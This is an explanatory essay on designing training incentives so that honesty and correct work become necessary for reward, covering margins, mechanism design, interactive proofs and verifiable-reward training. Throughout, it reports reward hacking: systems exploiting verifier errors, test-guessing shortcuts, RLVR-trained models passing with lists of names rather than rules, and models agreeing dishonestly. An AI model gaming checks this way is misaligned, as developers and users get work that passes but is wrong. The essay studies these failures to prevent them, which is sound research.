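# Designing incentives that make honesty and other desired traits necessary for AI systems

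## What makes a trait required by an objective rather than merely correlated with it?

Incentive design for AI systems aims to set up training so that a system can score well only if it has a trait its developers want, such as honesty. Developers choose an objective and run a procedure that raises the system's score, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they get whatever behaviour scores well. The system may turn out honest by luck, or because nothing dishonest would have scored as well. Only in the second case does the objective require honesty. The two cases can look alike from outside for a long time, and the difference may show only when the system becomes more capable than whoever checks its work.

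### How reward becomes behaviour

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning. A trained model holds a policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. In a language model the policy consists of probabilities: given a question, some answers are likely and others rare. During training the model produces several answers to a question, and a verifier (a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person) gives each answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that answers with above-average reward become more probable and the others less so. Then the loop starts again with another question. Written as a formula, training looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high average reward

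$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)],$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer drawn from the policy, and $R$ the verifier's number.

The training algorithm receives only the numerical reward, so if the verifier accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), the algorithm updates the model's parameters just as it would for a right one. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward by exploiting such errors instead of doing what the developers intended.

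### Required and correlated traits

A trait is *required* at a given level of reward if every policy that reaches that level has it. It is merely *correlated* if high-reward policies tend to have it but some policy without it also reaches that level.

Required traits do exist, and theorists have proved one case in detail. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue goals made of up to $n$ steps and succeed at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent. They showed that any such agent must have learned a model of its environment, however its makers built or trained it. The proof works by questioning the agent. One offers it either-or goals and watches which branch it goes for. Since the agent is competent, its choice shows which branch is likelier to succeed, and a series of such choices pins down the probability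 $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. The error of this estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an even chance ($P = 0.5$) and goals of 101 steps, the error bound is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of their surroundings, so an agent can't avoid the result by randomising.

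The same trait stops being required when the objective changes. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only has to get the next state right can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing useful about the environment's probabilities. Whether a trait is required therefore depends on the objective and the level of reward.

There is no comparable theorem for honesty. An agent needs information about its world to choose well, but a good liar also needs to know the truth, so rewarding competence can produce knowledge without producing honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately by eliciting what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training, while honesty fell (a rank correlation of about −0.6). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that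 larger open-source models were more accurate but not consistently more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74% for honesty without extended reasoning and 69% with it. These models date from early 2025 or before, and comparisons across companies mix the effect of computing power with everything else the companies did differently. The figures also do not show that training rewarded the lies, but they are evidence against the hope that models become honest simply by becoming more capable.

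### The margin

The *margin* is the highest reward a system can get with the trait minus the highest it can get without it. When the margin is positive, the incentive binds, meaning that any policy that scores higher than the best policy without the trait must have the trait. A policy that scores lower may or may not have it.

A system that writes programs, with hidden tests as the verifier, can solve a problem honestly or take a shortcut by writing a program that recognises likely test inputs and returns the expected outputs. (All figures in this example are invented.) A weak system scores 0.70 on average by honest work. Its best shortcut scores only 0.40, because the system guesses badly at what the tests contain. The margin is 0.30, and every policy scoring above 0.40 solves problems honestly.

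Suppose a stronger system faces the same tests and earns 0.90 for honest work. It can also infer the tests' likely design from the task description, and its best shortcut earns 0.97, so the margin is −0.07. Honest work earns 0.20 more than before and the tests have not changed, but honesty has gone from required to optional because the shortcut now earns the highest reward.

A more capable system can do everything a weaker one can, and more. The best reward it can get honestly therefore cannot fall, and neither can the best reward it can get dishonestly, but the two need not rise at the same rate. The difficulty of the problems limits honest work, while the quality of the verifier limits shortcuts. If the verifier stays fixed while the system improves, the system can exploit more of the verifier's errors. The *capability gap* is the amount by which the system's ability exceeds the verifier's.

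When the margin is negative, training can still produce an honest system, but this is no longer guaranteed. For example, training that starts from an honest policy may settle at 0.90 without ever finding the shortcut. The example also makes honesty look easier to secure than it would be in real training, because it assumes a policy either always cheats or never does. A real policy can solve the problems it finds easy and cheat on the rest. To beat such a policy, one that never cheats needs a positive margin on each task, including the tasks it can't solve. A high average margin can hide tasks where it has no such advantage.

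Experiments have produced something like the reversal in the example. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' capacity, their training time, how finely they could act and how well they could observe. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behaviour shifted at a threshold and the true reward dropped sharply. A developer who had tested only agents below the threshold would have had little warning of the drop.

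In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy for the true reward *unhackable* if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two non-constant linear functions differ by more than a positive scale, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

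That result is severe, but it concerns only whether a bad pair of policies exists. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it does not settle whether the policy that training produces does well or badly. A positive margin is a weaker requirement than unhackability. It concerns one trait and only the top of the score range, so the margin can be positive under a reward that is hackable elsewhere. A correlation between the trait and the reward gives less assurance than a positive margin. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) showed that optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward can break the correlation and leave the true reward lower than before.

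### Rules for participants who pursue their own payoff

Economists faced the same problem with people. *Mechanism design* means choosing rules for participants who pursue their own payoff and know things the designer does not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who treated a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. Rules are *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully or acting as asked. For honesty, the margin is the participant's payoff from telling the truth minus their payoff from the best lie, and it must not be negative.

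The strongest version makes honesty a *dominant strategy*, one that is best whatever the other participants do. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found rules of this kind for paying for public goods. Suppose a village is deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 100 (the numbers are again invented). Everyone reports what the bridge is worth to them, and the village builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each person then pays the cost minus the sum of everybody else's reports. If the others report 70 in total, Anna would pay 30. If the bridge is worth 60 to her and she says so, it gets built and she is 30 better off, but if she reports 20, it doesn't get built. If it is worth only 20 to her and she says so, it doesn't get built and she pays nothing, but if she reports 60, she pays 30 for something worth 20. She can't gain by lying, because her report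 affects whether the bridge is built but not what she pays for it.

Such rules are rare. The fees above usually don't add up to the cost of the bridge, and the Academy's paper describes a proof by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that in quite general settings the only rule with a dominant strategy is dictatorship. Designers therefore often settle for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by being the only one to switch. Honesty is then the best strategy for each participant as long as the others are honest too.

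Suppose two models judge the same claims, and each earns a point whenever their verdicts agree. If both check carefully and report what they find, neither gains by departing as long as the other does the same. This is also true if both answer "true" every time, and they then agree more often with less work. The rules have an honest equilibrium, but they do not require honesty, because a dishonest pair scores at least as well. Real markets have the same problem. The Academy's paper describes auctions in which bidders can tacitly divide the goods among themselves at a very low price, and reports the view that such collusion plagued the British electricity market. Designing rules whose every equilibrium is good is a separate and harder task, which economists call implementation.

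The theory needs some adjustment for AI because, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) note in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, AI agents act as well as report. Incentive compatibility therefore has to cover obedience as well as honesty, including cases where an agent misreports and then disobeys. They mostly require only that the desired behaviour be an equilibrium, and leave the stricter requirement that it be the only one to later work. They also argue that a model can behave in ways that look strategic without understanding the strategy. If developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, the misconduct that remains is the kind they do not detect. Selection by reward is therefore enough to make incentives matter, even if a model has no payoff to pursue.

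### Effort moves to what is measured

The traits discussed so far all affect the score, but many virtues do not. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classical account of what happens to those virtues. It opens with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

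The opponents' view rests on a model in which a worker divides effort between an unmeasured task and a measured one, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the worker's pay without adding to the burden, so under any positive $\alpha$ the worker puts no effort into the unmeasured task. If the job is worthless without that task, the employer does best with $\alpha = 0$, a flat wage, even when good measures of the other task are available. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure.

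Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat wage works only because they assume that people do some work willingly without incentives. The nearest counterpart in a model would be good habits left over from earlier training, but reinforcement learning changes the policy that holds those habits. In their more hopeful case, effort on one task makes the other easier, so rewarding the measured task also encourages work on the unmeasured one. An unrewarded trait can survive this way, but it is only correlated with the objective and lasts only as long as the rewarded work keeps making it easier.

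Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restated the argument for trained AI systems. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. They prove that the agent never gives an uncovered quality more than the ideal amount of effort, and generally gives it less. The proof assumes that reward adds weight only to the covered qualities, which is close to assuming the conclusion, and they leave experimental tests to future work. The only exception they allow is an evaluation that covers every quality, which they think is possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. When qualities improve together, effort spent on a covered quality also improves an uncovered one, but this only reduces the shortfall unless the two are perfectly linked. They also conjecture, with only a partial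 analysis, that beyond some level of ability an agent gains by making its output harder to evaluate.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the margin positive. Programs can check answers automatically, which helps most where checking an answer is easier than producing a correct one. Detectors can look for deception so that training can penalise it, and consistency checks and cross-examination can make a false story harder to maintain. Designers can also score models by comparing their reports with one another's, or have two systems debate before a judge and reward the winner.

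## When is an answer easier to check than to produce?

The obvious way to find the two primes whose product is 8,051 is to try dividing it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which works on the 23rd attempt, at 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. This difference is called a *verification-generation asymmetry*, meaning that checking a proposed answer takes less work than producing a correct one.

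The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can check them against their product in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. If the work that developers want from AI had this property, a weak verifier could judge a much stronger system. A stronger system could exploit more of the errors in a test suite, but multiplication has no errors to exploit. Apart from 1 × 8,051, which the verifier can rule out in advance, no wrong pair of whole numbers multiplies to 8,051.

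### Certificates

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need, has a name for questions of this kind. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. For the question "Does 8,051 have a divisor between 2 and 90?", the number 83 is a certificate. Formally, there must be a checking program $V$ such that, for every question $x$,

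$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff V(x, c) = 1 \text{ for some certificate } c.$$

Both the length of $c$ and the running time of $V$ must grow no faster than a polynomial in the question's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The important part for incentives is that when the answer is "no", $V$ rejects every certificate, including any that a brilliant liar could design.

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a "yes" with a certificate that $V$ accepts, and 0 for anything else. A false "yes" never earns a reward, so correctness is necessary for reward. The margin on each question is the system's chance of finding a certificate. A false answer still earns nothing when the system becomes more capable, unlike the shortcut in the earlier programming example.

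The rule doesn't require the system to admit ignorance, because a false claim and an honest "I don't know" both earn zero on a question the system can't answer. The rule also covers only the certified answer, not anything else the system says.

"No" answers are harder to certify than "yes" answers. As Cook points out, one can show that a solution exists by producing it, but someone who has found none may not have looked hard enough. Some problems still allow a certificate that no solution, or no better one, exists. Suppose a bakery earns 3 on each cake and 2 on each loaf, its oven holds four items, and it has sugar for two cakes. Two cakes and two loaves earn 10. If $x$ is the number of cakes and $y$ the number of loaves, doubling the oven limit gives $2x + 2y \le 8$, and adding the sugar limit $x \le 2$ gives $3x + 2y \le 10$, which proves that no plan earns more than 10. Solving a large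 version of this problem may take a powerful computer, but a phone can check the certificate.

The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP can also be answered quickly. Most theorists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. The incentive doesn't depend on the answer. Quick checking makes the rule practical, but correctness is necessary for reward because $V$ rejects every false certificate, and it would do so even if certificates were easy to find.

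### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no known short certificate, but a verifier can still test them by asking questions. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to him. A prover claims that one is red and the other green. Ben shows the prover one ball in each hand, then puts both hands behind his back and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he swaps the balls. He shows them again and asks the prover whether he swapped them.

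If the colours differ, the prover can see the answer and is right every time. If the balls are the same colour, both cases look alike, so a cheating prover has to guess and passes each round with probability 1/2. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is $1/2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576. More intelligence doesn't help the cheater, because the answer depends on a coin toss it hasn't seen.

If the reward is 1 for passing every round, the margin over guessing after $k$ rounds is $1 - 2^{-k}$. Training gives a system many attempts, and a guesser would win about ten of every ten million 20-round games. With 40 rounds, a guesser's chance of winning a game falls below one in a trillion.

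The same approach works for calculations far beyond the verifier's own computing power. Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up. A two-variable formula, $g(x,y) = x + 2xy$, is enough to show the method. Its four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the true total is 4, but a cheating prover claims it is 5.

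1. The verifier asks for the sum over $y$, written as a formula in $x$. The true formula is $4x$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The cheater needs 5, so it sends a false formula, such as $3x + 1$.
2. The verifier picks a random value for $x$, say 7. The false formula gives 22, so the cheater now has to defend the claim that $g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 22$. The true sum is 28.
3. The verifier asks for $g(7,y)$ as a formula in $y$. The true formula is $7 + 14y$, but the cheater needs values that add up to 22, so it sends $4 + 14y$.
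4. The verifier picks a random value for $y$, say 5. The cheater's formula gives 74. The verifier works out $g(7,5)$ for itself, gets 77, and rejects the claim.

A cheater who lies about one claim must then lie about a smaller one, and so on until the claim is small enough for the verifier to check alone. The cheater goes undetected only if the verifier picks a random number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the verifier does its arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ and picks its numbers from all $p$ possibilities, a cheater goes undetected over $n$ variables with probability at most $nd/p$. For 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime of about a trillion, this bound is about 3 in 10 billion.

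Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the class of questions for which a prover can convince a fast verifier of a true answer, but no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. *PSPACE* is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, as well as the "no" answers for which NP has no certificates. A weak verifier can therefore check answers it could not work out in any reasonable time. A verifier that questions several provers separately can check an even larger class of questions, and there are also complexity results for debate.

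The guarantee depends on three premises. The question must have an exact specification, because a proof about the wrong formula can still be valid. The prover must be unable to predict the verifier's random choices. A cheater who knew that the verifier would pick $x = 1$ could send $3x + 1$ and tell the truth from then on, because the false and true formulas both equal 4 at that point. The system must also be unable to tamper with the verifier, since if it could edit the verifier's record of the result, it could get a false answer accepted without a proof.

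The theorem also assumes that the honest prover has unlimited computing power. A real system may have a true answer but lack the computing power to prove it, in which case it gets no reward for being right.

### The dispute over everyday problems

Much of what people want from AI, such as research, software and advice, lacks an exact specification, and people have long disputed whether checking such work is still easier than producing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people draw too broad a lesson from P versus NP. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if checking is easier than solving for those problems, it may not be easier for others.

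His counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, explains how Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953. Rice proved that no general procedure can tell whether a given program has a particular property, such as correctly identifying prime numbers. The paper CSER was responding to applied Rice's proof to safety.

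One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that a verifier doesn't have to judge every program. The verifier can send back a program whose halting depends on a deep question in mathematics and ask for a simpler one, just as someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller one. Another commenter suggested a version of the certificate rule, in which whoever supplies the program should also supply a proof that it halts, and the verifier can reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

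Whoever produces a correct answer often knows something that makes it easy to check, so whether checking is easier than producing depends partly on whether the rules make them reveal it. In another example from the thread, the task is to produce a number that is the product of two primes, which is easy to do by multiplying two primes. A checker who sees only 8,051 has to factor it, so checking looks harder than producing. If the producer also hands over 83 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them and quickly test that both are prime.

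Rejecting unclear answers handles the halting example well. It also throws away some good answers, but a developer can often make up for that by asking for more. An adversary is harder to handle because it will look for wrong answers that the verifier believes it has understood. A commenter on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, separates outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from outputs that leave the reviewer confident but mistaken. Rejecting unclear answers doesn't prevent the confident mistakes. The commenter expects good reviewers to make few of them, but bases this on reviewing code written by people who mostly aren't trying to fool anyone.

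In computer security, for example, a defender has to search a whole program for a single flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere in it. The optimists in the thread reply that another AI system can do the searching, so that a person only has to confirm the flaws it reports. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier to decide whether a reported bug is real than to find it.

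This makes it easier to show that code is insecure than to show that it is secure, because a reported flaw proves insecurity and there is no comparable proof of security. One commenter objected that developers could fix every reported flaw and, when the reports stopped, still not know whether the code was safe. The lack of new reports is good evidence of safety only if the searching system could have found any remaining flaws and would have reported them. The problem is then to ensure that the system has both the ability and the incentive to do so.

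The two sides also disagree about whether some flaws are hard to recognise even after they are pointed out. One commenter had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found the tricks easy for laypeople to recognise once explained. The other side replied that people would usually fail to notice counterexamples, so their absence proves little. The commenter answered that people can look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and can settle whether a supposed flaw is real by attacking the program. This is a good test for software, but advice and long-term plans can rarely be tested as quickly.

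In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends his argument to ordinary shopping. He expects that most objects in his house have flaws that he didn't notice when he bought them and that would have been worth the extra cost to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that people shift effort toward what is measured. Wentworth's best guess is that Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, disagrees with him and thinks that solutions are generally easy to verify.

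Checking fails for different reasons in Wentworth's examples. He can't write down what would make a refrigerator the best one for his long-term values. Even a formal proof wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about those values. In another example, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. Nobody has the information to tell whether a particular worker did the job properly.

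A commenter pointed out that choosing a refrigerator isn't a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody can describe a procedure that would solve it, however slow. The commenter contrasted it with counting the solutions of a logical formula, where a slow procedure exists but checking the answer is, on the usual view, also hard. As far as anyone knows, a single written certificate can't make the total easy to check, but a verifier that can question a prover can check it using the method Lund and his colleagues designed for this kind of counting. Such questioning can make up for a verifier's limited computing power, but it can't help when nobody has specified what counts as a correct answer, as with the refrigerator.

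Christiano's side can fairly answer that a refrigerator buyer doesn't have to find every fault, only to end up with something better than they could have made themselves, and buyers usually manage that. This is a good defence of delegation but a much weaker one of incentives, because the manufacturer can still earn full payment for a product with faults that the buyer can't see.

### Cheap, usually right, or hard to fool

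The slogan "verification is easier than generation" can stand for three different claims:

- checking an answer is cheaper than producing one;
- checking is accurate on ordinary answers, including honest mistakes;
- checking is accurate on answers chosen to deceive the checker.

To survive a growing capability gap, an incentive needs a check that stays accurate even when systems are trained to pass it. A check that takes little effort may be unreliable. A check that is accurate on ordinary answers may still accept a few wrong ones, and a system trained for reward can learn to find them.

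Suppose a question has 1,000 plausible wrong answers and the verifier accepts 10 of them. (The figures are invented.) A system that makes mistakes at random gets paid for 1% of them. A system that knows which 10 the verifier accepts gets paid every time. The system doesn't need to understand the verifier to get there, because 300 random wrong answers include an accepted one with a probability of about 95%, and training then makes that answer more likely. The best reward for a wrong answer is therefore not the verifier's average error but

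$$\max_{y \in W} \Pr[V \text{ accepts } y],$$

where $W$ is the set of wrong answers that the system can find. A more capable system has a larger $W$, but certificates and interactive proofs limit this maximum over all wrong answers, so the growth makes no difference to them. An accuracy figure from a sample of ordinary answers sets no such limit.

One commenter argued that checking is easier than producing, citing peer review and fraud investigation. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Another participant replied that reviewers and investigators are not expected to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence. The first commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that threat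 either, and that delegation to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

Whether a meaningful chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating depends on how often honest work succeeds. If cheating earns a reward of 1 when it escapes detection and 0 when the verifier catches it, which happens with probability 0.3, it earns 0.7 on average. Honest work is then the better strategy for a system that can do the job honestly 90% of the time, but cheating is better on a harder job where honest work succeeds half the time. The incentive therefore fails first on difficult tasks, where people most want help. Training may also lower the chance of detection by reinforcing the cheats that escape.

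The same distinction matters when researchers measure the gap between how well a model generates answers and how well it verifies them. One way is to have the model answer each question ten times and a verifier choose one of the answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a single attempt is right 60% of the time, at least one of the ten is right on 85% of questions, and the verifier's choice is right on 75%. The verifier adds 15 points to a single attempt, but on 10% of questions it misses an available correct answer. Both results come from a model attempting to answer correctly, so they don't measure resistance to deception. To test that, researchers would have to reward a system for getting wrong answers accepted and measure how often it succeeds as its ability grows.

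Cheap and usually accurate checks do matter for what AI systems learn to do. In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

- people agree on what counts as a good solution;
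- checking takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks quality closely;
- the verifier can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Under these conditions, a model can train for many steps and learn a lot from each. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by guessing and checking. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1.

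Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He adds that benchmarks without the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. So this record partly reflects the choice of easily checked tasks, which was Wentworth's complaint about NP. Wei accepts that checking is sometimes harder than producing. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that takes a moment to propose takes years to test. The Qwen team, which develops AI models at Alibaba, claims that in coding, checking has already become harder than producing.

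Developers can make answers easier to check by preparing in advance, as Wei points out. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem, and a computer with enough test cases can mark a program without anybody reading it. But an answer key usually requires someone to have solved the problem already, so it helps least with problems that only the AI system can solve. Tests don't require a known solution, but they check only the cases that someone thought to include.

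Wei's condition requires verdicts to correlate closely with quality, but training can break that correlation. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build and which any layperson can quickly see is working. But a layperson can't see whether the site protects its users' passwords. If their verdict decided the reward, a system would have to build a site that appeared to work, but it would earn as much for an insecure site as for a secure one.

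## Do automatically checked rewards make correct work a requirement?

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training in which a program checks each answer. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and code. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. From each reward, the algorithm then subtracts the average reward of all the answers to the same question. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each fail scores −0.25 and becomes less likely.

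A common version of the algorithm, GRPO, also divides the scores by how much the rewards vary within the group. If all eight answers pass, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

RLVR makes correct work necessary only if nothing else can pass the check.

### What each check requires

In mathematics, the checking program usually compares only the final answer with a stored one, so the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method and would still earn the full reward.

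Even a program that only compares answers can make mistakes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) note that a program that compares text would reject $\frac{1}{e^2} - \frac{1}{6}$ if the stored answer is $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, although the two are equal. More lenient programs can accept wrong answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested an open-source checker on 100 artificial answers. It accepted all 40 correct ones, but also 10 of the 60 that Ray counted as wrong. Those 10 had the right number somewhere in the text but didn't properly state it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer answer formats.

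For code, an automatic checker runs the model's solution against a set of tests, so the solution only has to work on the inputs in those tests. The tests also don't check how the model arrived at the solution, so copying a finished one gets the same reward as working it out. Weak tests are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

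Formal proof is the strictest of the three. The model writes a derivation in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A proof with a faulty step fails even if its conclusion is correct. Unless the checker has a bug, the model needs a valid derivation to earn the reward, however capable it becomes, because the proof contains everything needed to verify it.

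A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal theorem matches what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. If the formal version leaves out the word "prime", then $n = 1 + (n-1)$ proves it, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. Developers who write the theorem themselves can look for such mistakes before training. If the model also translates the question into formal language, it can earn a reward by choosing a translation that is easy to prove. Someone then has to check the statement, but not the proof.

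### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's errors matter more when a model can rely on them. Suppose a hypothetical model's honest work is correct, and passes, 60% of the time, but one in 100 of its outputs is of a kind that is always wrong and always passes. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.6 and the wrong kind earns 1, so honest work's margin over the wrong kind is −0.4.

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are at first wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the other 99% are ordinary attempts, about 60% of which are correct and rewarded. If each round of training makes each kind of output more common in proportion to its average reward, the wrongly accepted answers make up half of all outputs after nine rounds and 99% after 18. The average reward rises from 0.60 to almost 1, while the share of correct outputs falls from 59% to less than 1%.

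Suppose a second verifier has no such blind spot but reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. A correct output then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Honest work earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and no wrong output can earn more than 0.2 on average, so the margin is 0.36. Correct work still earns the most, even though the second verifier makes 20 times as many errors at first.

In general, if the verifier reverses its verdicts with probability $p$, the difference in average reward between a correct and a wrong output shrinks from 1 to $1-2p$. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, allow for different rates of the two errors. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho_0$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho_1$, the difference is

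$$1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1.$$

Training still favours correct answers as long as this is positive and every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. In the first example, one kind of wrong answer always passes, so the average rates are misleading.

A wrong answer that passes an automatic check can be quick to find. Ray built a deliberately flawed mathematics checker and let a simple search program submit answers from a fixed pool. In 94 of 100 trials, the program needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed, and it never needed more than four.

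Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of random grading errors by training an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. They reversed the test results of every answer in a randomly chosen share of groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within 1 percentage point of training without noise. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The 20% result is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

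Reversing the results for a whole group is also fairly mild noise, because it reverses the update for that question while most updates still go the right way. When the researchers instead reversed the results of individual answers, at a rate of only 10%, the model's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though this comes from two runs. In every case, they redrew the errors each time a question came up, so no particular wrong answer could keep passing. The experiment therefore supports the part of the example above about random errors but doesn't test the part about systematic errors.

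Which systematic errors a verifier makes matters more than how many it makes. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and other wrong answers on only one problem each. They then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed the answer that passed on every problem, and the other removed all the answers that passed on a single problem.

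At the training speed the researchers would normally have chosen, the model was 98.7% accurate after the first repair and 90.9% accurate after the second, a gap of about 8 points. At three times that speed, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 0.97 throughout, so a developer watching it would have had no warning.

This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. If the verifier accepts "07" on one problem, training can make "07" more likely on the others too. Training on problems that reject "07" makes it less likely again, but if the verifier accepts a wrong answer on every problem, nothing counteracts the increase. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared an error no longer made a difference. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers planted the errors in its initial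 training, so the 38 points don't predict the damage in a real system.

### Shortcuts in models trained with RLVR

Real models do exploit systematic gaps. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly. A list of the eastbound trains by name would also pass, although it doesn't explain the difference.

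To detect such lists, they renamed the trains and cars, kept all their features the same and checked each answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. The models in their test that had gone through RLVR (the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3) often gave lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which they classed as trained without RLVR, never did. Some of the lists were written as rules that contained the names.

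Of the 498 lists, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. This fits the idea of a margin, since a shortcut's advantage over honest work grows as the work gets harder. GPT-5-mini gave no lists at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, which suggests that more thinking can go into finding the shortcut.

The models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap opened midway through training between how often the model passed the first check and how often it passed after renaming, and the gap kept growing. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. To earn that reward, the model had to give an answer that didn't depend on names. It still didn't have to find the pattern, because a "rule" that described every eastbound train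 in full detail could pass the renaming check too.

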